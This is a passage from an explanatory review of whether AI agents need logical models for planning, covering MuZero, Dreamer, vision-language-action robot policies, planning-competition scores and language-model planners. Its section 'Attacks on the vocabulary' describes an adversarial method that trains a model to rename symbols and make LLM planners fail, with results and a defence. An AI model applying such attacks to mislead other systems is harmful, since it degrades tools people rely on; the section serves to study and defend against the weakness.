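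During training, MuZero replays recorded games and applies the dynamics function for five steps, using the moves actually played. It then adjusts all three functions so that their outputs match the observed rewards, the later results and the moves that the search preferred. The hidden state only has to support these predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so no particular number in it has to record where the package is.

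MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model remained as useful as the true rules even when the search ran a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, perhaps because the model was less accurate, and the network played well even without searching ahead. Planning contributed more during Atari training. A similar network trained on *Ms. Pac-Man* with Q-learning and no search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

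Dreamer uses its world model for practice instead of search. In the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, training starts from a remembered situation. One network, the actor, chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state and reward. This continues for 16 imagined steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come later. The actor then adjusts its choices to increase the total, roughly

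r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₆ + γ¹⁶v,

where v is the critic's estimate. When the agent acts in the real environment, the actor chooses immediately, without looking ahead. With one set of settings, Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human data or a curriculum.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded play and then trained inside its own predictions, without practising in the real environment. This approach would suit robots that could break things while learning. The model needs labels for the players' actions in only a small part of the recordings. With 100 labelled hours, it gained more than 80 per cent of the accuracy that labelling every hour would have added.

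Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of hour-long Minecraft games. A human player needs about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one, and with Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away shrinks to about 10⁻³¹ of its value. The researchers therefore defined 20 smaller tasks and gave the agent a fixed sequence of them to follow during the test. That sequence is a plan that a planner could have derived from the game's crafting rules.

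Dreamer 4's memory also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. In a logical state, by contrast, a package stays where it is until an action moves it.

Sutton considers the central problem unsolved. In the Sequoia interview, he says the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allows that there may be counterexamples. MuZero looks like one. Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered for itself, since a model of the next second or millisecond does not help with planning a flight to another city.

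### Robot policies that take instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions straight into movements, do not even need to predict the future. Engineers usually build them by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it on recordings of robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one example, π0.7, which joins a language model with four billion parameters to a network of 860 million that generates the motion. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's most recent VLA.

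Critics of explicit logical models point to what a fixed set of predicates leaves out. The fact hold(p) is either true or false, so it does not record how firmly the gripper holds the package, whether the tape is slippery or whether the cardboard has started to buckle. An engineer can add a predicate for each of these, but only after thinking of it. In a world model or a VLA, contact and friction can affect the network's numbers without anyone having named them. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on robot recordings, people could steer the simulated arm to press a ball onto a plate or drag a towel, and no short list of facts captures the shape of a towel. A company that packs online orders using models from the start-up Physical Intelligence reports on the start-up's website that conventional automation had failed to handle soft packaging and varied items, and that VLAs offer a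 recipe that improves "with data scale rather than engineering hours".

VLAs also handle unfamiliar objects better than planners do. A planner can use only the objects and types in its problem file, while a VLA trained to pick up red pencils may also pick up blue ones, an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *π0.5* (2025) reports successful tests in three homes that the robot had never seen, with tasks such as putting dishes in a sink.

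Bilevel planning offers a reply on grip and friction, since the logical model needs them only when they affect a later step.

Many VLAs also divide a task into subgoals. Given "place the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first produces a simpler instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements that carry it out. In *Actions as Language* (2025), the model writes every stage as text, starting with the next subtask, then a description of how the gripper should move, and finally the numerical commands as digits. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a world model, so the system predicts future latent states before choosing its actions.

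A subgoal in plain language resembles a logical action and can name any object that the language model has words for, but it has no stated preconditions or effects. The sentence "pick up the cup" doesn't specify that the robot's hand must be empty or how to tell when the step is complete, so the network has to have learned both.

Planners have their clearest advantage in combining familiar skills in new ways, since any action can follow any other if its preconditions hold. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls complicated new combinations the hardest task for VLAs. But *π0.7* (2026), the start-up Physical Intelligence's own announcement, reports "the first signs of compositional generalization", including a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so.

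In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead proposes that neural networks recognise patterns and classical methods handle planning. He cites an experiment on the Towers of Hanoi in which such a hybrid beat vision-language-action models and used far less energy. He concedes that the hybrid was built specifically for that task, and says a general system should "induce what is needed for the particular occasion".

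### Long plans in plain text

The newest argument comes from language models trained to reason at length before answering. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave such models new problems from planning competition domains and used VAL to check the answers. The models had no tools, so they had to write out every action. The best of them solved slightly more problems than the strongest classical planners. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one had 1,729. In Blocksworld, the best model often used the simple strategy of first putting every block on the table.

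These models had no planning algorithm written by people, as the bitter lesson would predict. However, Sutton's own views only partly support this argument. He told Patel that language models use huge amounts of computation but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The experiment also kept the logical model from the classical approach, since each model under test received the domain and the problem in PDDL. The result therefore weakens the case for a separate search program more than the case for a logical model. VAL needed the same PDDL to confirm that the plans were correct.

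Planning researchers also object that language models lack guarantees and need far more hardware. A language model is not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or any plan at all, although VAL can reject the invalid ones. Classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plans. They also run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Cheaper computation will weaken the hardware objection, but it will not provide the missing guarantees.

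### Evidence that would separate the views

Sutton and Geffner both want agents to learn abstractions and plan with them, and both think that hand-written knowledge does not scale. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes, for example, that robots in homes meet a vast range of objects they have never seen. No engineer can list all of these objects in advance. Sutton and Geffner disagree about whether designers should decide beforehand that the learned abstractions will take a logical form.

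Researchers could compare how well systems with and without predicates generalise by training both on deliveries of up to five packages and testing them on fifty. If a network without predicates succeeded, and its plans grew only in proportion to the number of packages, logical structure would not be necessary for this kind of generalisation. A fair comparison would also include packages that differ in ways the predicates do not cover, such as having wet cardboard.

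The data and energy each system uses also matter, as do the hours people spend on predicates and labelling functions. A large VLA takes a lot of data and energy to train, but that training can serve thousands of tasks, whereas a domain model serves one family of problems. Some logical systems also depend on large pretrained networks to interpret images, so a share of that training belongs in their total.

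The remaining test is whether a person can detect a faulty plan before the robot moves. With schemas, a validator can do this, and researchers can measure how often an approved plan still fails when executed. For a latent model, researchers would have to show that they can reliably read facts such as "the package is at B" from the hidden state, including in situations unlike those in training. If they could, the logical model would lose much of its advantage in checking plans.

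## Whether logical models help agents solve larger problems

Planning researchers already train systems on small problems and test them on much larger ones. Most of these experiments use problems from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so researchers can directly compare learned policies, learned heuristics and classical planners. But nearly all of these systems use a logical model, so the scores are better evidence of how to use such a model than of whether an agent needs one.

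### The 2023 Learning Track

Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), in *IPC 2023*, describe the rules of the track, which they organised. Each team submitted two programs. For each of ten domains, the first program had up to 24 hours to learn from about 99 easy problems. The second used what the first had learned to solve 90 new problems (30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard). For each problem, it had one processor core, 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

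In nine of the domains, a simple strategy solves every problem, and the organisers programmed these strategies to produce sample plans. The object counts below come from Aichmüller and colleagues and include every object in the problem file, such as grid cells.

| Domain | Simple strategy | Objects, largest training problem | Objects, largest test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Unstack the misplaced blocks, then build the towers from the bottom up | 29 | 488 |
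| Childsnack | Make all the sandwiches, then carry them from table to table on one tray | 52 | 1,327 |
| Ferry | Take the cars across one at a time | 35 | 1,461 |
| Floortile | Have each robot paint one column, then let one robot paint the rest | 45 | 1,022 |
| Miconic | Run the lift up and then down, stopping wherever a passenger gets on or off | 30 | 681 |
| Rovers | Collect the samples and images one at a time, then transmit the data | 36 | 596 |
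| Satellite | Take the images one at a time, calibrating the instrument first | 43 | 402 |
| Sokoban | None known | 177 | 9,884 |
| Spanner | Pick up one spanner for each nut on the way to the gate | 28 | 833 |
| Transport | Deliver the packages one at a time with a single vehicle | 45 | 354 |

A program that discovered these strategies could solve nearly everything outside Sokoban. The track therefore mostly measures whether a method can find a simple strategy in small problems and carry it out quickly in large ones.

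No team in the 2023 competition beat ordinary planners. The organisers scored each plan by dividing the best known plan length by the plan's own length, and a perfect total was 900. The winner, GOFAI, learns which actions a planner can probably ignore, and it scored 508.5. LAMA, which learns nothing, scored 517.6, and Fast Downward Stone Soup, which runs several search methods in turn, scored 574.1. Muninn, which used the relational network of Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, scored 226.3, but its designers had built it for graphics cards and the organisers ran it without one.

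The tracks announced for the 2026 International Planning Competition include numeric planning, where a state can contain quantities such as fuel. The 2026 International Epistemic Planning Competition covers planning about what agents know. Neither tests learning from small problems, so researchers still rely on the 2023 set.

### Scores on the 900 test problems

In May 2026, Aichmüller and colleagues published the highest score so far among the methods compared here, 668 solved problems. Their policy uses a short lookahead and then commits to one of the states it reaches. The table counts solved problems out of 90 per domain, regardless of plan length.

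| Domain | Aichmüller and colleagues' policy | Distincter | LAMA | WL-GOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 88 | 57 | 75 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 30 | 73 |
| Satellite | 88 | 48 | 90 | 53 |
| Transport | 86 | 50 | 72 | 29 |
| Ferry | 80 | 83 | 74 | 76 |
| Rovers | 67 | 42 | 78 | 37 |
| Childsnack | 64 | 64 | 36 | 29 |
| Sokoban | 13 | 32 | 44 | 38 |
| Floortile | 0 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
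| Total | 668 | 589 | 586 | 502 |

The policy performs better relative to LAMA as problems get larger. LAMA solved 285 of the 300 easy problems and the policy solved 253, with the whole difference coming from Sokoban and Floortile. The policy solved 233 medium problems to LAMA's 193, and 182 hard problems to LAMA's 108. In Blocksworld, the policy solved all 30 hard problems and LAMA solved three.

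The systems ran under different limits. The policy had an hour per problem and a graphics card, and LAMA had an hour and 90 gigabytes of memory. Aichmüller and colleagues copied the scores of Distincter and WL-GOOSE from the original papers, where each run had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes. Under these smaller limits, LAMA solved 557 problems in the study that introduced WL-GOOSE and 563 in the one that introduced Distincter, so the extra time and memory added fewer than 30. If Distincter gained as much, it would still solve about 50 fewer problems than the policy.

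The policy's score also benefits from selection. Aichmüller and colleagues trained it five times per domain, tested the five best saved versions and reported the best result. In their experiments, the score fell to 620 when they removed one part of the network's input, but only to 645 when they also removed another. Removing more information should not help, so a difference of about 25 problems may well be luck. The policy's lead of 79 is much larger.

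On eleven other domains, where the test problems are less extreme, the policy solved 1,570 of 1,576 problems and LAMA solved 1,437. Almost all of that gap comes from Goldminer, a grid domain where a robot clears a path to gold.

Heuristics written by language models are close behind on the competition problems. The counterexample method of Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp solves 623 of the 900. The simpler method of picking the best of 25 programs solves 450 of 720 problems in eight domains with GPT-5, according to an online leaderboard. Both methods start from the same PDDL files as LAMA.

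### Representation, lookahead and training

Aichmüller and colleagues also tested versions of their policy with parts removed. The "new encoding" puts the whole lookahead into a single input, and the "old encoding" describes each state separately. The scores below are totals across the ten domains, with 300 problems at each level.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, listed by name and arguments | 246 | 177 | 96 | 519 |
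| Single actions, new encoding | 254 | 209 | 79 | 542 |
| Ordinary lookahead, new encoding | 251 | 205 | 73 | 529 |
| Abstracted lookahead, old encoding | 250 | 158 | 49 | 457 |
| Abstracted lookahead, new encoding | 253 | 233 | 182 | 668 |

The five versions perform almost equally on easy problems, so the design matters mainly when problems grow. The full gain requires both the lookahead and the new encoding. The abstracted lookahead with the old encoding did worse than no lookahead, and the new encoding without lookahead solved 126 fewer problems than the full system, 103 of them hard.

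Both parts depend on the logical model. The program generates the lookahead states by applying the schemas and decides which ones to keep by checking for new facts. A simulator without predicates could generate future states, but it would need another way to choose which ones to keep. The experiment does not show how well such a substitute would work, because even the version that scored 457 received its states as facts.

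Training matters as much as the design. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a relational network by using it to guide weighted A\*, a version of A\* that puts extra weight on the estimated distance to the goal. When the search finds a plan, the network learns from the plan and from any dead ends, which makes the next search quicker. The resulting policy, which chooses one action at a time, solved about 62 per cent of the competition problems. The same kind of network solved about 15 per cent when trained in the manner of AlphaZero, with a tree search that looks ahead only from the current state. Both had the same logical model, so having one does not ensure that a system will learn a strategy that works on larger problems.

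In Floortile, for example, every policy in the table above scored zero, even though the domain has a simple strategy. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to the policies' reliance on hindsight relabelling, because a robot that has painted itself into a corner has achieved little worth learning from. The policy that trained on the results of a search solved 20 per cent of the problems.

Search can also leave a system with nothing to learn from. In a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, the search never reached the goal during training, and the system then solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. Earlier systems, which gave the search a larger budget whenever it failed, had solved them all.

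After training, the same network can choose actions directly or guide a search. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner tried both, limiting the search to 10,000 states or one hour.

| Domain | Network chooses actions | Network guides a search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |
| All ten domains | about 62% | about 47% |

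Search helped in the two puzzle domains and hurt in most others. It hurt partly because large problems have a huge number of actions in each state, and partly because a search has to compare states from different branches, whereas a policy only ranks the actions available now. Suppose the network's estimates are 50 steps too high for every action in one state and 50 steps too low for every action in another. A policy would still choose the best action in either state, but a search would keep returning to the second one. The researchers found that the network's estimates became unreliable in this way on large problems, while its ranking of actions stayed more reliable.

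On 1,000 Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, the same size as those in training, the network alone solved 681. With search, it solved all of them after examining 207 states on average. LAMA also solved them all, but examined about 3,150 states.

### Language models without a search program

Corrêa and colleagues asked frontier language models to write whole plans without a planner. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains, leaving out Ferry and Satellite. The problems follow the size ranges of the competition's test set, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The largest Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, on which GPT-4 did badly in 2023, have five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem, and the classical planners ran under the competition's usual limits.

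The researchers also wrote a second version of every problem, replacing each name with a random string so that models get no help from ordinary words. In a similar test, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) renames the predicate "on" to "pred7" and the action "stack" to "act3". A classical planner gives the same results with either set of names. The table compares the study's two strongest language models from Google and OpenAI with Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition.

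| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
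| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner are about equal overall but have different strengths. Gemini did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, but solved only half as many Rovers problems as the planner. Small differences in the table mean little, because a single attempt leaves a lot to chance. For example, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner problems with the ordinary names and 41 with the scrambled ones, although scrambling should not make the problems easier.

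Models improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. When the names were scrambled, GPT-4.1 solved none. The loss from scrambling has also shrunk in the strongest models, from 41 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models would probably do better.

A model may recognise a famous puzzle even when its descriptive words are removed. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and saw it identify Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Without the words, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in the second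 group. However, Gemini had presumably seen all eight domains in training, and it may have picked up useful habits that helped even when it didn't name the domain.

These results take a lot of computation to produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at much greater length when the names were scrambled, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than a planner solving the same problem.

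Because all the prompts contained the PDDL files, the experiment tests only whether an agent needs a search program. Testing whether it needs the schemas would require giving the same language model the same tasks without stating the rules, for example by letting it act in a simulator and observe what happens.

### Attacks on the vocabulary

Misleading names can be harder for a language model than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a program to find such names. In the delivery domain, the program might rename pick as "abandon" and hold as "lost". The plan would have the same four steps, but a language model would have to reason against the usual meaning of the words.

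The attacker, Symbolic-Swapper, is a language model with three billion parameters. It proposes a new name for everything in a domain, and a DeepSeek model then tries to solve a problem that uses those names. The attacker receives a reward if the plan fails, a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals, and a penalty for formatting mistakes. Another language model reads some of the failed reasoning and writes advice for the attacker's next attempt. A symbolic solver checks that every renamed problem still has a solution.

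The researchers used three easy tasks: fetching a key to unlock a door, walking to a named object, and solving a small version of Blocksworld. They attacked two 2025 models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt.

| Task | R1, original names | R1, random words | R1, attack | o4-mini, original names | o4-mini, random words | o4-mini, attack |
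|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 83 | 73 | 14 | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go to an object | 97 | 94 | 29 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 33 | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The attack worked on o4-mini even though the attacker had trained only against a DeepSeek model. In Blocksworld, however, it did little more harm to o4-mini than random words did.

Adding a solver did not protect R1 under attack if the model had to translate the problem for the solver. When R1 wrote the task as an optimisation problem for a solver, its success on the door task fell from 98 to 3 per cent, because the error came before the solver started. Letting R1 act one step at a time and see the result of each action helped more. It still solved 53 per cent of the door tasks and 92 per cent of the object tasks under attack, though only 16 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks.

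Obadinma and Zhu also asked R1 to work out what the misleading names meant before planning. It recovered most of the original meanings and, after translating the tasks into ordinary words, solved most of them. R1 evidently had the knowledge it needed, but it could not interpret the names and plan reliably at the same time. Translating first therefore seems a simple defence against misleading names, at least for these tasks.

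The attacks test older models and describe the rules in English instead of PDDL, so their results do not carry over directly to Gemini's scores. Renaming is a weaker attack, but it had a stronger effect in *EvoPlan* (2026), where language models that planned directly solved none of the Blocksworld problems in two renamed versions. A system that combined the open model Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning solved 74 and 79 per cent of them, compared with nearly 100 per cent when the names were normal. The best models do better than zero, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of the 45 scrambled Blocksworld problems of Corrêa and colleagues, many of them much larger than PlanBench's.

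For an engineer, language models' sensitivity to names matters most when the names come from old databases or machine codes, or when someone might tamper with them. It matters less if the names are ordinary words and a validator checks the plan.

### Learning without the schemas

The closest thing to a test without the logical model comes from PushWorld, a benchmark of Sokoban-like puzzles in which the player pushes blocks of odd shapes. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, DQN and PPO, had been trained on it without schemas, learning only from the results of their own moves. On the basic level, DQN solved 20 of 200 test puzzles and PPO solved 11. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner wrote a PDDL version of the game and trained their relational network on it. The network solved 93 of the 200 when it chose actions directly and all of them when it guided a search.

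Most of that advantage came from the schemas and the search, since LAMA also solved all 200 without any training. On 63 harder, hand-designed puzzles, LAMA solved 60 and the network with search solved 48. The network with search examined about one-thirtieth as many states as LAMA, but it took several minutes per puzzle on average, while LAMA took less than one. Used alone, the network solved only five of the harder puzzles, so its strategy did not transfer well to new shapes.

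The DQN and PPO scores are hard to compare with the relational network's because they come from a 2023 paper, and DQN and PPO used different networks, training time and input. A modern learner without schemas could do much better if it had as much computation as its rivals. A person also had to write the PDDL, which is easy for a puzzle whose rules fit on a page and much harder for a kitchen.

PushWorld also exposed a weakness in learning from a fixed set of predicates. Five of the 68 harder puzzles used a predicate that had never appeared in training. The network has a separate part for each predicate, and the part needed for these puzzles was untrained, so the researchers left them out. A classical planner avoids this problem because the schemas specify what a new predicate does.

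## Whether logical models help robots with long tasks

In the planning competitions, a program knows the exact state, and every legal action works. A robot has to work out the state from its cameras and carry out each step with an arm that may miss. On a long task it can fail because it chooses the wrong step, misjudges the scene or fumbles a movement. A logical model helps most directly with choosing steps, and benchmarks differ in how much of their difficulty comes from that choice.

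| Benchmark | Typical task | What carries out the movements | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with blocks | Rebuild a tower of three or four blocks elsewhere | The system under test | Finding the right order of moves |
| Extended MetaWorld | Bring one to ten objects to their goals with one arm | The system under test | More objects than in training |
| VirtualHome, ALFWorld | Put things in the fridge; heat some food and put it away | The simulator | Finding objects and choosing valid actions |
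| LIBERO | Put a bowl in a drawer and close it | The system under test | Following instructions with varied objects, layouts and goals |
| BEHAVIOR | Cook, clean or tidy in a whole house | The system under test | Several minutes of walking, searching and handling objects with two arms |

### Towers of Hanoi with blocks

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the Towers of Hanoi, in an experiment that Gary Marcus cites in favour of hybrids. A simulated arm has to move a tower from the left of a table to the right, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes seven moves for three blocks and 15 for four. Each move is a pick and a place, so the robot has to complete 14 subtasks for three blocks and 30 for four.

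The researchers fine-tuned two copies of π0, an open-weight VLA from Physical Intelligence. The end-to-end copy received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The planner-guided copy received one subtask at a time, such as "Pick the red block", from a correct shortest plan. They compared both with the system of Lorang and colleagues, which infers a PDDL model from a graph of demonstrations and trains diffusion policies as skills. That system used the same two cameras as the VLAs and a trained detector to estimate where the blocks were.

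The VLAs learned from 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from other legal positions. The logical system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up one block and putting it down, with no examples of the game.

| Measure | End-to-end VLA | VLA given correct plans | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Success on three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
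| Success on four blocks (not in the VLAs' training data) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Subtasks completed, three blocks | 50% | 24% | 97% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block episode | 8.0 kJ | 6.9 kJ | 0.8 kJ |

Training the end-to-end VLA took about 19 kilowatt-hours, while training the logical system took about 0.25. The VLAs' energy use per episode would have been even higher if the researchers had not stopped runs that made no progress.

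Single-move success rates explain most of the planning system's advantage in the three-block result. If moves succeed independently, a robot that completes 87 per cent of them will finish seven in a row 38 per cent of the time, close to the 34 per cent observed. At 99 per cent per move, it will do so 93 per cent of the time. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to execution, since it retried missed grasps but kept missing the target. The failures were not really independent, though. Many runs failed within the first four subtasks, and most of the rest finished the game, which suggests that the network had partly memorised one trajectory.

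The planner-guided copy of the model was meant to separate planning from control. It always had the right plan, but it did worse than the copy without one. It succeeded at 60 per cent of individual moves, and at that rate it would finish only about 3 per cent of games even with a correct plan. The researchers suspect that training on many different commands made its movements less precise.

In the four-block game, the first move goes to the middle of the table, whereas with three blocks it goes to the right. Both VLAs carried the block to the right. The end-to-end copy had no information that could have corrected this, but the guided copy repeated the three-block move even though its command named the middle. The logical system needed no new training, because its planner applied the same learned operator to one more block.

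The logical system also filters out objects that are irrelevant to each skill, which probably helped. The experiment does not separate this benefit from the benefit of planning.

A language model could have supplied the plans. Given the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, taking about a minute each time. Two small open models never wrote a valid plan. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so a symbolic planner's advantage in ordering a few dozen steps is probably smaller now.

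Several choices favoured the logical side. The puzzle has fixed rules and a state that a few facts describe completely, and the researchers tested only one VLA. They gave the end-to-end copy no rules, while the logical system used a person's labels to link the demonstrations, and those links show which moves are legal. Pierrick Lorang and Matthias Scheutz helped design the logical system and also helped run the comparison. The official training code for π0 applied a conversion to the recorded movements that this dataset did not need. Duggan and colleagues kept it but say that switching it off did not change the trends.

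One way to get a vision-language-action model (VLA) to follow a plan is to show it the target. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) drew a ring around the right place in the camera image, and a fine-tuned π0.5 model completed all 25 trials of handling instruments on a real robot. They plan to use a graph of task steps to choose the targets, but have not yet tested the whole system.

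### More objects than in training

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of task length in a different way with BISON, their system that learns rules from demonstrations. They built four kinds of simulated environment (Blocks, Factory, Colour and Gacha) from MetaWorld, a standard set of short tasks for a robot arm. Each also has a version in which objects sometimes jump to a new place. They trained every system on 200 successful runs with three objects, then tested it on problems with one to ten objects.

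BISON solved 79 per cent on average. Two versions of SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, solved none. Their failure is weak evidence about the value of logic, because the VLAs received images and text while all the other systems received processed object positions. SmolVLA also performs poorly on the original MetaWorld, where it and other VLAs solve at most 45 per cent of the hard tasks. The version fine-tuned on MetaWorld could move a single block, but only when both the block and its goal were in the area it had trained on.

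The other baselines are more informative because they had the same processed input. These are the results in the Factory environment with jumping objects.

| What chooses the next step | Success |
|---|---|
| A network that sees only positions | 0% |
| A network that also sees the logical facts | 7% |
| A planner that plans once | 0% |
| A planner that replans when no action fits | 51% or 59%, depending on the planner |
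| BISON's learned rules | 62% |

The planners and BISON used the same network design for the movements, so the differences in the table come from how each method chose its steps. Adding the facts to a network's input barely helped. A separate program that chose one logical action at a time did help, so that the network had to learn only how to perform that action. Making only one plan failed because objects moved in ways that the logical model did not predict. BISON's rules did slightly better than replanning here, but the gap is too small to mean much.

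In the plain Blocks environment, the network with facts solved 33 per cent and BISON 99 per cent. Networks without a logical layer often performed worse with more than six objects. Choosing steps was not BISON's bottleneck at any size. When Chen and colleagues left out the physical movements, the rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in seconds, while LAMA struggled with a few hundred within a 100-second limit.

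The planners scored zero in Gacha, where the robot starts with incomplete information. They treat missing facts as false, so they plan from an incorrect description of the world. BISON treats missing facts as unknown and solved about 65 per cent. So a logical model can handle missing information, but not with the usual planners.

Results varied widely between training runs, which the averages do not show. BISON solved 54 per cent of Colour problems when objects stayed put and 99 per cent when they jumped at random. Such jumps are unlikely to make a task easier, so the gap probably reflects how well the movement network happened to train. People also wrote the predicates and schemas for all of these environments, and the labelling functions used exact positions. A robot that had to derive the facts from camera images would make more mistakes.

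### Choosing actions in simulated homes

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) test an agent that starts from camera images. It issues commands such as opening the fridge, and the simulator carries out the movements. The 200 problems in VirtualHome involve loading a dishwasher, microwave or fridge, or preparing food. The 134 problems in ALFWorld involve putting objects away, sometimes after cleaning, heating or cooling them, and require more searching, often inside closed containers.

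The agent first uses a vision-language model to decide where to look. A control program records facts such as "the apple is in the fridge", but only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction confirm them. A language model then writes a plan, while a program blocks any text that would not form the name of an applicable action. For example, the model cannot write that the agent puts the apple down unless the agent would be holding it at that point. A tree search compares the possible continuations using standard planning heuristics.

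| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters, acting directly | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters, acting directly | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, acting directly | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Two-phase agent, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Two-phase agent, 9 billion parameters | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Two-phase agent, 27 billion parameters | 99.0% | 95.5% |

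The smallest Qwen with the logical model did better than a Qwen almost seven times its size without it. Part of this improvement came from the human-designed program that controlled exploration. To isolate the planning phase, Albinhassan and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter model the same recorded facts in each test and varied only how it planned.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
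|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan freely | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Can write only applicable actions | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Searches, but may write any action | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Searches among applicable actions | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In ALFWorld, the model did worse when it planned from the facts alone than when it acted directly from images, probably because a direct agent gets an error message after each bad action and can try another. Combining preconditions with search produced the gain. In VirtualHome, either preconditions or search was enough. VirtualHome is easier because its successful plans never exceed eight steps, whereas ALFWorld plans average eight and can reach thirty.

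The main comparison leaves out a classical planner, which could search the same PDDL problem directly, so the results are stronger evidence for the schemas than for the language model that plans with them. Across the three model sizes, most of the remaining failures came from perception. For instance, the vision-language model might miss a fork that blended into the table, and the planner cannot plan for an object missing from the state. People wrote the schemas, and a fixed program translated each benchmark's goals into logic. Neither benchmark therefore tested whether the agent understood a loosely worded request.

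### Tracking steps inside a VLA

A VLA can use logical structure without a planner. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) uses a fixed grammar to split an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into three steps: pick, place and close. The VLA receives the whole instruction and the current step. A pointer moves to the next step only if a small trained classifier judges the current one complete and the gripper's state satisfies a rule. The rule for a pick is that the gripper has closed without its fingers meeting, so something must be between them.

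The system has no schemas and does no search. It takes the order of the steps from the person who gave the instruction, so it could not solve the Towers of Hanoi from a picture of the goal.

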